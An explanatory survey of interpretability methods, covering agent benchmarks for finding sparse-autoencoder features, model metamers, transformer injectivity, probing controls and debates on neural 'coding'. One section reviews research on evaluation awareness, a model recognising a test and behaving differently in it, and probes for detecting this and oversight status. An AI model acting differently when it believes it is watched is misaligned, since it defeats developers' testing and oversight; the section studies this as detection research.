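InterpAgent and DAFI usually start from a feature and look for a label. *SAEScientist-Bench* instead gives an agent a concept, such as cats or tax filing, and the agent must find the feature that represents it best. Each of the 20 tasks uses one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, whose sparse autoencoder has 131,072 features. The agent writes up to 64 texts at a time and can check either which features the texts activate most or how strongly they activate particular candidates. When it has settled on an answer, it submits one feature.

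Tan and colleagues then test that feature on 20 texts the agent hasn't seen. Eight express the concept, eight are *hard negatives*, which are easily mistaken for texts that express it, and four are unrelated. For Portuguese, the hard negatives include English sentences about Portuguese and sentences in Spanish and Italian. The activation score is 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), where AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. This equals Cliff's delta multiplied by 100, with negative results counted as 0.

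The best of the ten agents, which used the model Kimi K3, scored 92.91 over three runs of each task. This corresponds to an average chance of about 96% that a text expressing the concept activated the submitted feature more than a control did. The lowest-scoring agent got 83.36, and reference features chosen by experts scored 98.92.

The agents did worse at finding features that stood out from the rest of the dictionary. Tan and colleagues ranked all the features by activation on each of the eight texts that expressed the concept, and averaged the ranks. If the submitted feature has an average rank of r and the expert feature has one of e, the rank score is

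100 × 2e / (r + e)

A score of 100 means the agent's feature and the expert feature are equally prominent. The agent using GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature that perfectly separated Portuguese texts from the controls. But the feature's average rank was about 643, compared with 13 for the expert feature, so its rank score was only 3.97. Claude Opus 5 had the best average across all tasks, at 75.35. The agents' features also performed worse than the expert features when Tan and colleagues used them to change what the model wrote.

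Writing more texts didn't reliably help. The agent using GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 115 different texts per task and the agent using Kimi K3 wrote about 39, but the Kimi K3 agent scored higher on both activation and rank.

Good controls sometimes determined which feature an agent chose. In the cat task, the agent using Claude Opus 5 found a feature whose activation was 32.92 for a sentence about a cat on a windowsill. It then tested texts that contain the letters "cat" but are not about the animal. The agent rejected the feature because its activation was 44.00 for "Copycat killer" and 24.54 for "Catalytic converter". It instead chose the expert feature, whose activation was 30.96 for the sentence about the cat, 1.27 for "Copycat killer" and 0 for "Catalytic converter".

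An agent can write a good control and still misread the result. In one Portuguese task, one agent wrote a passage about a trip to the bakery in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature it submitted had an activation of 3.81 for the Portuguese version and 4.50 for the English one. The agent using GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature that represents patients' symptoms, and its control described the work, family and habits of a 55-year-old accountant with no symptoms. Its chosen feature had an activation of 70.25 for that text, which the agent's report treated as negligible.

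Other agents had too few positive examples. Three of them submitted the same feature for Portuguese. Its activation was 33.83 for a Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings, but 0 for a Portuguese request to book a restaurant table.

### When one model writes both the label and the test

By default, InterpAgent uses the same language model to propose a label and to write the prompts that test it. An alternative that the model misses when it writes the label may also be missing from the controls. For example, if it tests the label "plural nouns" only with pairs like "key" and "keys", a feature that responds to a final "s" will pass every test. A hundred more prompts of the same kind would increase statistical significance without making the label more likely to be right.

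A second problem is that the winning label's score tends to be too high when the winner is chosen by the same scores that guided the revisions. The same problem arises when an experimenter searches for a neuron and tests it on the same sentences. If ten labels are equally good and their scores follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. New prompts are needed to measure how good the winning label is.

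Having the agent check its own work doesn't fully solve either problem. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent modelled on MAIA that tests its conclusion on newly generated images and then decides whether to continue. The new images can reveal a mistake, but the agent still decides what they contain.

Liu and colleagues took more precautions. Their agent runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also does the scoring, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the results again without seeing the original scores. The two models agreed on whether a description passed in 87.1% of cases for the feature's effect on the output and 80.4% for the link between input and output. Two researchers also rated the descriptions of that link for 40 features, without seeing the agent's scores or each other's ratings. One agreed with the agent on 95% of the pass decisions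 and the other on 92.5%, though both were authors of the paper.

None of these checks covered the positive and boundary prompts. The activations for those prompts are measured directly, so they don't need a judge, but the choice of prompts could still be one-sided, as it was for the Italian label. Liu and colleagues also set aside 50 features to test whether DAFI learned from experience. The share of these that passed every test rose from 58% to 92% after DAFI had worked on 120 other features. This shows that its methods carried over to new features, but passing still depended on the same kind of tests.

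The hidden texts in *SAEScientist-Bench* are a stronger safeguard, because the agents can't adjust them to suit the features they chose. The comparison with the expert features is less fair, because Tan and colleagues had already used the hidden texts to check most of those features. The experts' near-perfect activation score was therefore partly guaranteed in advance.

The hidden texts can also miss some of what a feature responds to. The expert feature for Portuguese separated them perfectly. But when the agent using GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an English passage about the Portuguese language, the feature's activation was 33.67, higher than for either of two passages the agent had written in Portuguese. In another run, the activation reached 45.58 on a French passage about Brazil. The feature seems to respond to Portuguese-speaking countries as well as to the language.

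## When a network treats two inputs as the same

The agents in the previous section edited a prompt and checked whether a feature's activation changed. Researchers can also look for very different inputs that produce the same activations. In image and sound networks they can make such inputs on demand, and at late layers most of them look or sound like noise. In language models, two different prompts almost never produce the same layer state, even before training, so a difference between two whole layer states is very weak evidence about any particular property.

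### Making a metamer from noise

Metamers were originally lights of different wavelengths that look identical to people. In 2023, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues created the equivalent for artificial networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A *model metamer* is an input that produces nearly the same activations at one chosen stage of a network as a natural image or sound does.

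To make one from a photo of a bear, they ran the photo through the network and recorded the activations at the chosen stage as a list, A. They then ran an image of random noise, recorded its activations, A′, and measured the mismatch:

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The computer works out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value slightly would reduce the mismatch, then adjusts all the pixels a little. Feather and colleagues repeated this 24,000 times, halving the largest allowed adjustment every 3,000 steps and keeping the network's weights fixed. They started from noise so that any resemblance to a bear would come only from matching the activations.

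The match is never exact, so they needed a rule for what counted as success. They measured similarity in three ways (two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio), and each measure had to fall outside its range for a million random pairs of training examples. The network also had to put the metamer in the same category as the original.

The metamers were made only at stages where all the network's branches had rejoined. All later stages depend on the input only through such a stage, so two inputs that produce the same activations there also match at every later stage. Their activations at earlier stages can still differ, and usually do.

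The noise left many activations at 0. Because ReLU is flat below zero, small changes to the pixels had no effect on those activations, so the computer couldn't calculate which way to adjust the pixels. Feather and colleagues therefore calculated the adjustments as if ReLU at that stage had a slope of 1 everywhere.

### What people recognised

The vision experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bears, clocks and trucks. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 icons. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer from one stage, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen the original. Most experiments had 20 to 23 participants. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people correctly classified about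 89% of natural images.

The first five networks included the two that ranked highest at the time on a benchmark for predicting brain responses. People could recognise metamers from the early stages, which closely resembled the original photographs. People's scores fell for metamers from later stages and were near chance for those from the last ones, although the networks still classified these metamers as well as they classified the originals. The participants' wrong answers at the late stages showed no reliable pattern, so the images apparently didn't even suggest a similar category. Five more networks, trained on larger datasets, gave the same result.

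Two networks that recognise spoken words did too. Participants heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 words. They did much worse on metamers from late stages, which sounded like noise.

Feather and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the unrecognisable metamers. Poor matching wasn't the cause, because the quality of the match didn't predict whether people recognised a metamer. Category labels weren't the cause either, because networks trained without labels also produced unrecognisable metamers. Image networks often rely more on texture than people do, but training them on images with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, didn't make their metamers easier to recognise.

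### Changes that made metamers more recognisable

*Adversarial training* did the most to make metamers recognisable to people. It adds a tiny change to each training image, calculated to make the network misclassify it, and trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. All five vision networks trained this way had more recognisable metamers than standard ones. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this benefit. Even with adversarial training, people recognised metamers from the late stages of these networks less well than natural images.

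Resistance to adversarial attacks doesn't fully explain why adversarial training affects how recognisable a network's metamers are. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between this resistance and the recognisability of final-stage metamers was 0.31, which wasn't statistically significant. Feather told MIT News, in *Study: Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do*, that "we don't really know why" the training has such a large effect.

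Another change was meant to reduce *aliasing*, which occurs when a network shrinks an image by skipping positions and turns fine patterns into false coarse ones. Blurring before each such step made metamers from the middle stages of AlexNet much easier to recognise, but hardly helped at the final stages. A different modification made AlexNet about as resistant to attacks as blurring did, but its metamers were less recognisable than those from the blurred network.

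Another option is to keep the network unchanged and require the metamer to be smooth. This improved recognition somewhat, though less than adversarial training did. It also weakens the test, because the smoothness comes from the search procedure rather than the network.

Feather and colleagues then showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Networks mostly failed on the same metamers as people, and the correlation between human and network recognition was 0.86 for vision networks and 0.94 for sound networks. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network, and that recognising objects doesn't require ignoring it.

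*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that late-layer metamers of single networks were unrecognisable, but that matching several networks at once could produce natural-looking images. The search switched to a different network every few steps. An image that matches several networks must keep everything that at least one of them responds to, so fewer details can vary.

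*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks whose inputs are sets of linked points. *MAME* (2025) extends it to humans, using feedback from observers to guide the search because nobody can calculate pixel adjustments from the wiring of a living brain.

### What a metamer adds to a matched pair

A matched pair tests a property that the experimenter already has in mind. Making a metamer doesn't require a hypothesis, because the search can change anything about the input that doesn't affect the activations at the chosen stage. It can therefore reveal an insensitivity that nobody thought to test for. If a photo of a bear and a patch of static produce nearly the same activations, those activations don't occur only for bears, no matter how well the stage separates bears from dogs in photographs.

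But a metamer can't show that the stage ignores every difference between the two images. A cone that responds equally to a dim light and a brighter one of another wavelength is still sensitive to wavelength, because changing the wavelength alone would alter its response. Likewise, the bear's outline might affect the activations while something in the static makes up for its absence. Metamers are therefore strong evidence against selectivity but weak evidence against sensitivity. Testing sensitivity to outlines would still require matched pairs in which only the outline changes.

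Some metamers must exist at the final stage, whatever the network has learned. ResNet50, one of the networks in the study, takes in about 150,000 numbers per image and ends with 1,000. A continuous function from that many freely varying numbers to so few must send some different inputs to the same output. The useful information is therefore which images the network treats as the same.

A network can also pass the test without being much like a person. Feather and colleagues point out that a network would pass if it just copied its input, because its only metamer would be the original image.

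### Why different prompts give different layer states

A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of prompts up to a given length is finite, and a language model can give each one its own layer state. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a standard transformer's starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, then with probability one no two prompts produce the same state at the last token. This remains true after any finite number of training steps.

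A network with only one neuron shows the main idea. Suppose it has two inputs and computes

h = tanh(w1·x1 + w2·x2)

The function tanh is smooth and always rises as its input rises. Input 10 gives tanh(w1) and input 01 gives tanh(w2), so the two inputs *collide*, or produce the same activation, only if w1 equals w2. On a graph with w1 on one axis and w2 on the other, the points where w1 equals w2 form a diagonal line. A line has no area, so a randomly chosen point has zero chance of falling on it. In the exclusive-or network from earlier, 01 and 10 collided only because both weights were set by hand to exactly 1.

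Nikolaou and colleagues extend this to a full transformer. For two prompts s and s′ and weights θ, they define

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

where r is the state at the last token. D is zero exactly when the prompts collide. They show that D is *real-analytic*, which means that near any point it equals a power series. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like the diagonal line above.

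We therefore need to find only one set of weights for which the prompts don't collide. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can make the last state depend only on that token and its position. If they first differ at an earlier token, one attention head (a part of the network that copies information between positions) can copy that token's information to the end. In both cases D isn't zero everywhere, so random weights avoid a collision with probability one. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, random weights also avoid collisions in all pairs at once with probability one.

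Training doesn't make collisions likely, even though it changes the weights in a very non-random way. The proof shows that a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the cloud of possible weights but can't flatten it onto a set with no volume. For example, if there is one weight, w, and the training loss is w²/2, a step of size η changes w to (1 − η)w. With η at 0.5, different starting weights stay different. With η at 1, every starting weight becomes exactly 0, which is the kind of collapse that would invalidate the proof. The theorem excludes this case because it covers only step sizes between 0 and 1.

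Deliberate choices can still make a network treat two inputs as the same. If two words have exactly the same starting list of numbers, the network can't distinguish prompts that differ only in those words. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the argument to every layer and adds that the proof wouldn't cover clipping the weights or training at low precision.

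Low precision matters because the theorem is about real numbers with unlimited digits. The state of Llama-3.1-8B at one token is a list of 4,096 numbers. If each number takes up 16 bits, the whole state takes up 65,536 bits. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token of a prompt carries up to about 17 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible states, and some of those prompts must produce the same state. Almost all prompts of that length are gibberish, though, so we can't tell from this whether anyone will ever come across two that do.

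### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues tested this directly. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other text, recorded the last-token state of each, and compared every pair. That is about 5 billion comparisons per layer. They counted two states as colliding if the distance between them was below 0.000001, and they found no collisions in any model or layer. These were the smallest distances in four of the models:

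| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances grow with depth, but this doesn't mean later layers make prompts easier to tell apart. Von Strauss found a similar increase in Llama and Qwen models and attributes it to the activations getting larger. When he divided the distances by the activations' typical size, they were roughly constant across layers.

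Random prompts might be too different to collide, so Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to each of them, one at a time, and compared the results. They again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma3-1B. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model. That figure fits Gemma, whose vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts, but GPT-2 has a much smaller vocabulary, so its total must be lower.

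They also used the result to recover prompts from activations. A state depends only on the current token and those before it, so their algorithm can work from left to right. It tries tokens in the first position until one produces the recorded state, then keeps that token and moves on to the second position. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts, 10 of which were random strings, it recovered all 20 tokens of each prompt from GPT-2 Small's activations. This took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with more than an hour when the tokens were tried in random order.

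The algorithm needs the states at every position in one layer. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but recovering the prompt from that state would require searching over whole prompts instead of searching the vocabulary at each position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this to future work.

### Rounding the activations

To save memory, engineers often *quantise* a model, which means rounding its numbers to a small set of values. Four bits allow only 16 values. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 4 bits and still found no collisions. von Strauss rounded the activations instead. He found no collisions at 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

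Rounding the weights gives a slightly different network whose activations can still take a great many values, while rounding the activations merges nearby states directly. If the activations are rounded to whole numbers, for example, the states (2.1, 4.8) and (2.4, 5.3) both become (2, 5).

von Strauss also measured how close models come to colliding. He divided the distance between two states by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ, then looked at the pairs with the lowest results. These fell as prompts got longer, and also under heavier rounding. Changing one word in a long prompt can thus leave a difference that is real but very small.

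### Different prompts also give different outputs

The result extends to a model's output. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that two different prompts almost surely lead to different probabilities for the next token. They say this follows immediately from the earlier proof and don't claim it as a contribution. It does need a short argument, because softmax, the last step of a language model, isn't injective. It turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into the same probabilities as scores of 5, 4 and 3, so two prompts could have different final states but the same output. Hu and colleagues show that this also has probability zero.

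Their paper describes a case where such differences matter even though no reader could see them. They told a model to love a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. In 18 of 20 attempts, their method recovered a prompt that named the animal from the numbers alone.

Two prompts often have the same most likely next word, so an experimenter who compares only that word will see many identical outputs. If the experimenter compares the full list of probabilities, the outputs will differ for nearly every pair of prompts.

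### What this means for a whole layer state

If almost every pair of prompts gives different layer states, finding different states for "The key" and "The keys" is no evidence that the layer represents number. Two prompts that differ only in a typing error would also give different states, and so would different prompts in an untrained network, since the theorem holds for the random starting weights. Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and found no consistent change in the separation between prompts during training, after adjusting for the size of the activations.

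The sensitivity score from the first section fails in the same way. If the layer state identifies the prompt, it removes all uncertainty about anything the prompt determines. The score is then 1 both for whether the subject is plural and for whether the prompt contains an even number of vowels.

Specificity doesn't have this problem, but it isn't much use either, because it depends on the number of prompts. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely prompts, half of them with plural subjects. The layer state carries 10 bits of information, one of which is about grammatical number, so specificity is 0.1. With a million prompts, the same model would have a specificity of about 0.05.

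Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a method fails to read some property of a prompt from the activations, missing information can't be the reason. That is right, but it also means that the presence of information isn't a finding. How easy the information is to extract can differ between layers, or between a trained and an untrained network.

### Why one ReLU neuron is different

A single ReLU neuron often gives exactly the same activation for different inputs. If the small network above used ReLU instead of tanh, 10 and 01 would both give an activation of 0 whenever w1 and w2 were both negative. On the graph of the two weights, this is a quarter of the plane instead of a line. A random neuron would therefore have a one-in-four chance of giving both inputs an activation of 0, and slightly changing its weights usually wouldn't separate them.

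The chance that every neuron gives the same output for two different inputs falls quickly as neurons are added. With 20 independent random neurons, it is about one in a trillion. A whole layer of ReLU neurons can therefore distinguish nearly all inputs, even if each neuron fails to distinguish many of them. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues doesn't cover ReLU because it requires smooth activation functions.

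The curve detector 3b:379 is active in only about 11% of cases, so two cases picked at random have a 79% chance of both having an activation of exactly 0. Most pairs of inputs therefore produce the same activation in this neuron, although almost all pairs produce different states in a whole layer.

Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, and for them the theorem's reasoning applies even to one neuron. A common choice is GELU, which multiplies its input by the share of a standard bell curve that lies below it. For inputs of −5 and −6, ReLU outputs 0 for both, while GELU outputs about −0.0000014 and −0.000000006. The GELU outputs differ, but by far too little to suggest that the neuron represents anything. With such neurons, experimenters have to decide how large a difference counts.

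Sparse autoencoder features are often more like ReLU neurons. Many autoencoders use JumpReLU, a function that outputs 0 unless its input exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses this cutoff to compare texts by which features are active at the last token. The overlap between two texts is the number of features active for both, divided by the number active for at least one. If one text activates 40 features and another activates 50, with 30 in common, the overlap is 30/60, or 0.5.

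With this measure, the researchers can vary script and language separately. Serbian can be written in Cyrillic or Latin, so they can change the script while keeping the language and content the same. Comparing Serbian in Cyrillic with Russian changes the language but not the script. The overlap ignores how strongly each feature responds, so two texts with an overlap of 1 can still have different activations.

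### Comparing distances

With a whole layer state, the experimenter can ask how far apart two states are instead of whether they differ at all. A raw distance is hard to interpret because activations are larger in some layers than in others. Control edits provide a scale:

R = average distance after changing number / average distance after a control edit

If changing "key" to "keys" moves the state by 12 on average and changing "key" to "lens" moves it by 10, R is 1.2. An R well above 1 means the layer responds more to grammatical number than to the control edits. We can compare R across layers because the units cancel.

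A layer can still represent grammatical number clearly when R is close to 1. Suppose that any edit changes each of 4,096 activations by 0.1, up or down at random. The state then moves by 0.1 × √4,096, or 6.4. Now suppose that making a noun plural also moves the state by 1 in a fixed direction. The total distance becomes √(6.4² + 1²), or about 6.48, and R is only 1.01 because most of the distance comes from the random changes across all 4,096 activations. Along the fixed direction, however, the shift is 1 and the random variation is about 0.1, which gives a d′ of about 10.

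Distances can still be informative when researchers compare them with one another. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) ran 2,048 texts from the internet through Llama-3.1-8B and, for one text about climbing, found the ten others with the most similar states at layer 10. Seven of those ten were also among the ten most similar at a layer of a different language model. Two random sets of ten would share about 0.05 texts on average. This is a single example, but that much overlap can't come just from all the states being different. The overlap doesn't show what the texts have in common, and to a reader they seemed to have little.

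### Separating two groups with a weighted sum

Another substitute is *linear separability*. The experimenter looks for a weighted sum of the activations that is above a threshold for every plural sentence and below it for every singular one. This is stricter than requiring the activations to differ. In the exclusive-or example, the four inputs were all different, but no weighted sum of x1 and x2 could separate the two groups.

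In a large layer, however, the requirement is too easy to meet with a few sentences. Suppose an experimenter has 200 sentences and labels half of them "A" and half "B" by tossing a coin. Separating them means choosing weights w and a constant b such that

w·h + b = 1 for every A, and w·h + b = −1 for every B

where h is the layer state for each sentence. That is 200 equations. A layer with 4,096 neurons provides 4,097 unknowns, counting b, so the equations have a solution unless the states happen to line up in a special way. The separation would be perfect and completely meaningless.

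The experimenter therefore has to test the weights on new sentences with new nouns, as in a search for neurons. Labels assigned by coin toss can't be predicted for new sentences, so accuracy would drop to about 50%. If the weights for grammatical number still predict it correctly, the layer's activations have something in common across different plural sentences.

When properties are linearly separable, a network can also ignore one without discarding it. Suppose a layer has two activations, one representing the identity of an object in a picture and the other its angle. The states (1, 0.3) and (1, 0.9) are different, but a later neuron with weights of 1 and 0 receives the same input from both. Feather and colleagues suggest that brains may work like this, keeping an object's identity and angle and reading them out separately. Their networks were trained on a single task, so training did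 less to preserve information irrelevant to that task.

An injective layer can still contain highly selective features, because the layer as a whole distinguishes all prompts even when the activation along one direction in it is the same for most of them.

### Running the same test on a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a comparison with random networks, which is still useful because new sentences don't remove every effect unrelated to training. How useful it is depends on how the experimenter changes the property.

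If nouns such as "key" and "lamp" and their plurals are each a single token, an untrained network starts with a separate random list of numbers for each one, so "keys" is no more similar to "lamps" than to "lamp". A random neuron's activation may rise for one plural and fall for another. The network distinguishes "key" from "keys" and "lamp" from "lamps", but it has no consistent response to plurals, and a test on new nouns would show that.

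In the pairs "one deer" and "three deer", and "one sheep" and "three sheep", the noun's spelling stays the same and "one" always changes to "three". Even with random weights, attention mixes some information from the earlier word into the state at the noun. The change from "one" to "three" therefore shifts a given neuron's activation in roughly the same direction whichever noun follows. Many neurons with random weights would pass this test, even on new nouns, without having learned anything about number.

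Using several different cues, such as "three", "many" and "these", would help, because nothing would make a random network treat them alike. Fitting a linear separator on some cues and testing it on others would also help. If the separator works on the new cues in the trained network but not in the random ones, the shared response must come from training.

An experimenter can also randomise only part of the network. A trained model's starting lists for "keys" and "lamps" may already share something, and a neuron in a later layer could respond to plurals simply because of that similarity. Keeping the trained lists but randomising all the later weights would show how much of the neuron's response comes from the lists.

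If the measured difference is the same in the trained network and the random network, it isn't evidence of learning, but the trained network could still use a difference that existed before training.

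## What a selective response leaves open

Suppose a neuron passes every test described so far. Its activation is higher for the plural sentence in each matched pair, the result holds for new nouns, control edits barely change it, and networks with random weights show nothing similar. The label "plural subjects" could still be wrong. Some other property may have changed along with number in every pair, or the result may depend on something the experimenter kept fixed. The neuron may also respond to inputs that weren't tested. A neuron that doesn't respond to number may still help represent it in combination with other neurons.

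### Detecting a test, or detecting its format

Developers test language models before releasing them, so it matters whether a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. Much of the evidence for it comes from *probes*, which are weighted sums of a layer's activations that researchers fit to separate two groups of prompts, here benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. But unlike most ordinary requests, benchmark questions usually have a rigid format, such as a question followed by four lettered options.

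Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a factorial design to separate the two properties. The ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. A language model rewrote suitable ones in benchmark format without calling them a test. For evaluation text in a casual format, Devbunova took the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark. The probes used the last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the shares of prompts that two probes at layer 24 labelled as evaluation:

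| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| ShareGPT requests | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MuTual opening lines | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT requests | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was trained only on the first two groups. On the other two, its labels matched the format and were wrong about the context almost every time. Length doesn't explain this. The benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the original requests only 113, so Devbunova chose requests that matched the questions' lengths. Formal language doesn't explain it either, because when requests were rewritten in an academic tone without a benchmark template, the probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation. Some of the benchmark-style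 rewrites accidentally included answers. Removing these raised the share labelled as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the answers had made the effect look smaller.

The paired probe learned from all four groups and made far fewer mistakes. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn context when format no longer reveals it. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because only the standard probe was tested on kinds of prompt it hadn't been trained on. Also, all the deployment text came from ShareGPT, so the paired probe may have learned to recognise ShareGPT. It labelled every MuTual line as evaluation, though the opening line of a conversation gives a reader little reason to suspect a test. It labelled none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation, though they were written for tests.

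Nobody can fully separate context from the text of a prompt, either. If a user pastes a benchmark question into a chat and everything else in the input is the same, the model's activations are the same as in the real test. A probe can therefore respond only to signs of a test in the input, such as four lettered options. Many people would probably also guess that the rewritten requests came from a test. The 94.5% result is strong evidence that the standard probe doesn't track where a prompt came from. It isn't evidence that models lack evaluation awareness, and Devbunova doesn't claim it is.

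In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked the models themselves to classify the same four groups of prompts. The best area under the ROC curve across 32 runs was 0.622, where 0.5 is chance. Gemma2-9B-Instruct had scored 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts but scored only 0.508 here. Format apparently explained much of these models' earlier success too.

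Nayan and colleagues trained probes on questions about whether the model was under its developers' oversight, then reworded other questions from the same set. Rewording reduced the accuracy of Gemma2-9B-Instruct's own answers from 0.575 to 0.338, but the probes' scores stayed at 0.98 or above, so the probes can't have relied on the exact wording. But the rewording was meant to preserve each question's meaning, so any difference in topic between the two groups of questions could still have helped the probes.

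*Matched pairs can remove the difference in topic.* *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style and length. One prompt in each pair mentions something such as a benchmark or a test, and the other reads like a user asking for help. The matching makes format an unlikely explanation, but words like "test" appear only in the evaluation prompts. A prompt from a student who wants help revising for a test would be a good control.

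### What a tuning curve leaves out

A tuning curve for angle shows a neuron's response to each angle while contrast, size and everything else stay fixed. Brette (2018) argues in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* that this makes it misleading to say the neuron "encodes" angle. Anyone who uses the curve to work out the angle also needs to know the experimental conditions, which the neuron's response doesn't include.

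For example, suppose a neuron's response is the bell curve from the section on curve detectors multiplied by the contrast c, which runs from 0 to 1:

r = c × exp(−θ² / (2 × 20²))

At full contrast, a response of 0.5 means that the line is about 24 degrees from the preferred angle. At half contrast, the same response means that the line is exactly at the preferred angle. The experimenter, who set the contrast, can tell which case it is, but a cell that receives only this response gets the same input in both cases. Brette writes in the blog post *Rate vs. timing (XIV) The neural "code"* that "codes" is therefore "just a more appealing way of saying 'varies'".

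Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, replied to 27 published commentaries on his article. One of his examples is the primary visual cortex, where a cell's tuning curve depends on what the animal is doing. Charles Gilbert and Wu Li had proposed that higher areas instruct these cells to perform a certain calculation and then interpret the result accordingly. Brette asks what happens if several higher areas send conflicting instructions.

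De Wit and coauthors agreed that researchers focus too much on what they themselves can decode, and suggested asking what the brain could decode. Brette answered that the brain doesn't convert its activity back into angles and contrasts, so "decode" is still only a metaphor. Lehky and Sereno suggested studying the responses of whole populations of cells and the relations between those responses. Brette thought this approach had the same problem, because the one noticing the relations is still an outside observer.

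For an artificial network, Lehky and Sereno's suggestion does solve part of the problem. Suppose a second neuron depends on contrast in the same way but prefers an angle 40 degrees away. Dividing the first response by the second cancels the contrast:

r₁ / r₂ = exp(2 − θ/10)

The ratio is about 7.4 for a line at 0 degrees and 0.7 for one at 24 degrees, at any contrast. Later layers can approximate a calculation like this, and training adjusts them to work with the earlier neurons. Brette also asks how a brain could keep its decoding matched to cells whose responses adapt over time. That problem doesn't arise in a trained network with fixed weights. His argument still counts against labelling the first neuron an angle detector, because its activation alone doesn't determine the angle.

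Other commentators brought up evidence about causes. Huetz and coauthors pointed out that electrically stimulating the visual cortex changes what is seen, and Gulli proposed a checklist of further tests to establish causation. Brette accepts that neural activity has effects but thinks that "A causes B" is often the wrong kind of explanation. He imagines an office with twelve employees and ten parking spaces. An experiment on one employee would confirm that arriving earlier makes finding a space more likely, but if everyone arrived earlier, two people would still have nowhere to park.

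Barack and Jaegle replied that simple relations between pairs of parts are compatible with a system full of loops. Brette answered with an example of three gears, each touching the other two, which jam together even though any two of them would turn.

This part of the dispute matters less for a single pass through a language model, which runs from input to output without loops. But testing one neuron at a time can still mislead when several act together. Santoro and coauthors brought the debate to AI in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019), arguing that the coding metaphor isn't a sufficient guide for building a system that learns to achieve goals in a changing environment. This concerns how to build a network, and someone studying a finished one still needs to find out what its activations depend on.

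### Weaker activations with different causes

A label based on the inputs that activate a neuron most may miss most of what the neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier, set one channel at a time to 0 and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. Ignoring whether the changes were good or bad, they then calculated how much of each channel's total effect came from the photographs that activated it most. These are the averages over all channels:

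| Photographs with the highest activations | Share of all photographs | Share of the channel's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% |

The top 100 photographs have about eight times the effect of an average 100, but they account for very little of the total. One popular labelling method uses only the top 15.

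Replacing activations with 0 probably makes the effect look more evenly spread. If a channel's activation is usually around 0.4, setting it to 0 changes it even on photographs where the activation is typical. Replacing it with the channel's average activation would put more weight on photographs where the activation is unusual. That might change the percentages a good deal, but it wouldn't make the weaker activations safe to ignore.

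Those weaker activations can have quite different causes. Channel 136 in the last block of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations the photographs mostly show dogs and similar animals. Labels based on the top photographs cover only the snow. Oikarinen and Weng treat snow and dogs as two separate roles. The channel may also have learned them together, since photographs of dog sleds contain both. Comparing its responses to dogs on grass, dogs on snow and snow without dogs would show whether either dogs or snow alone is enough to activate it.

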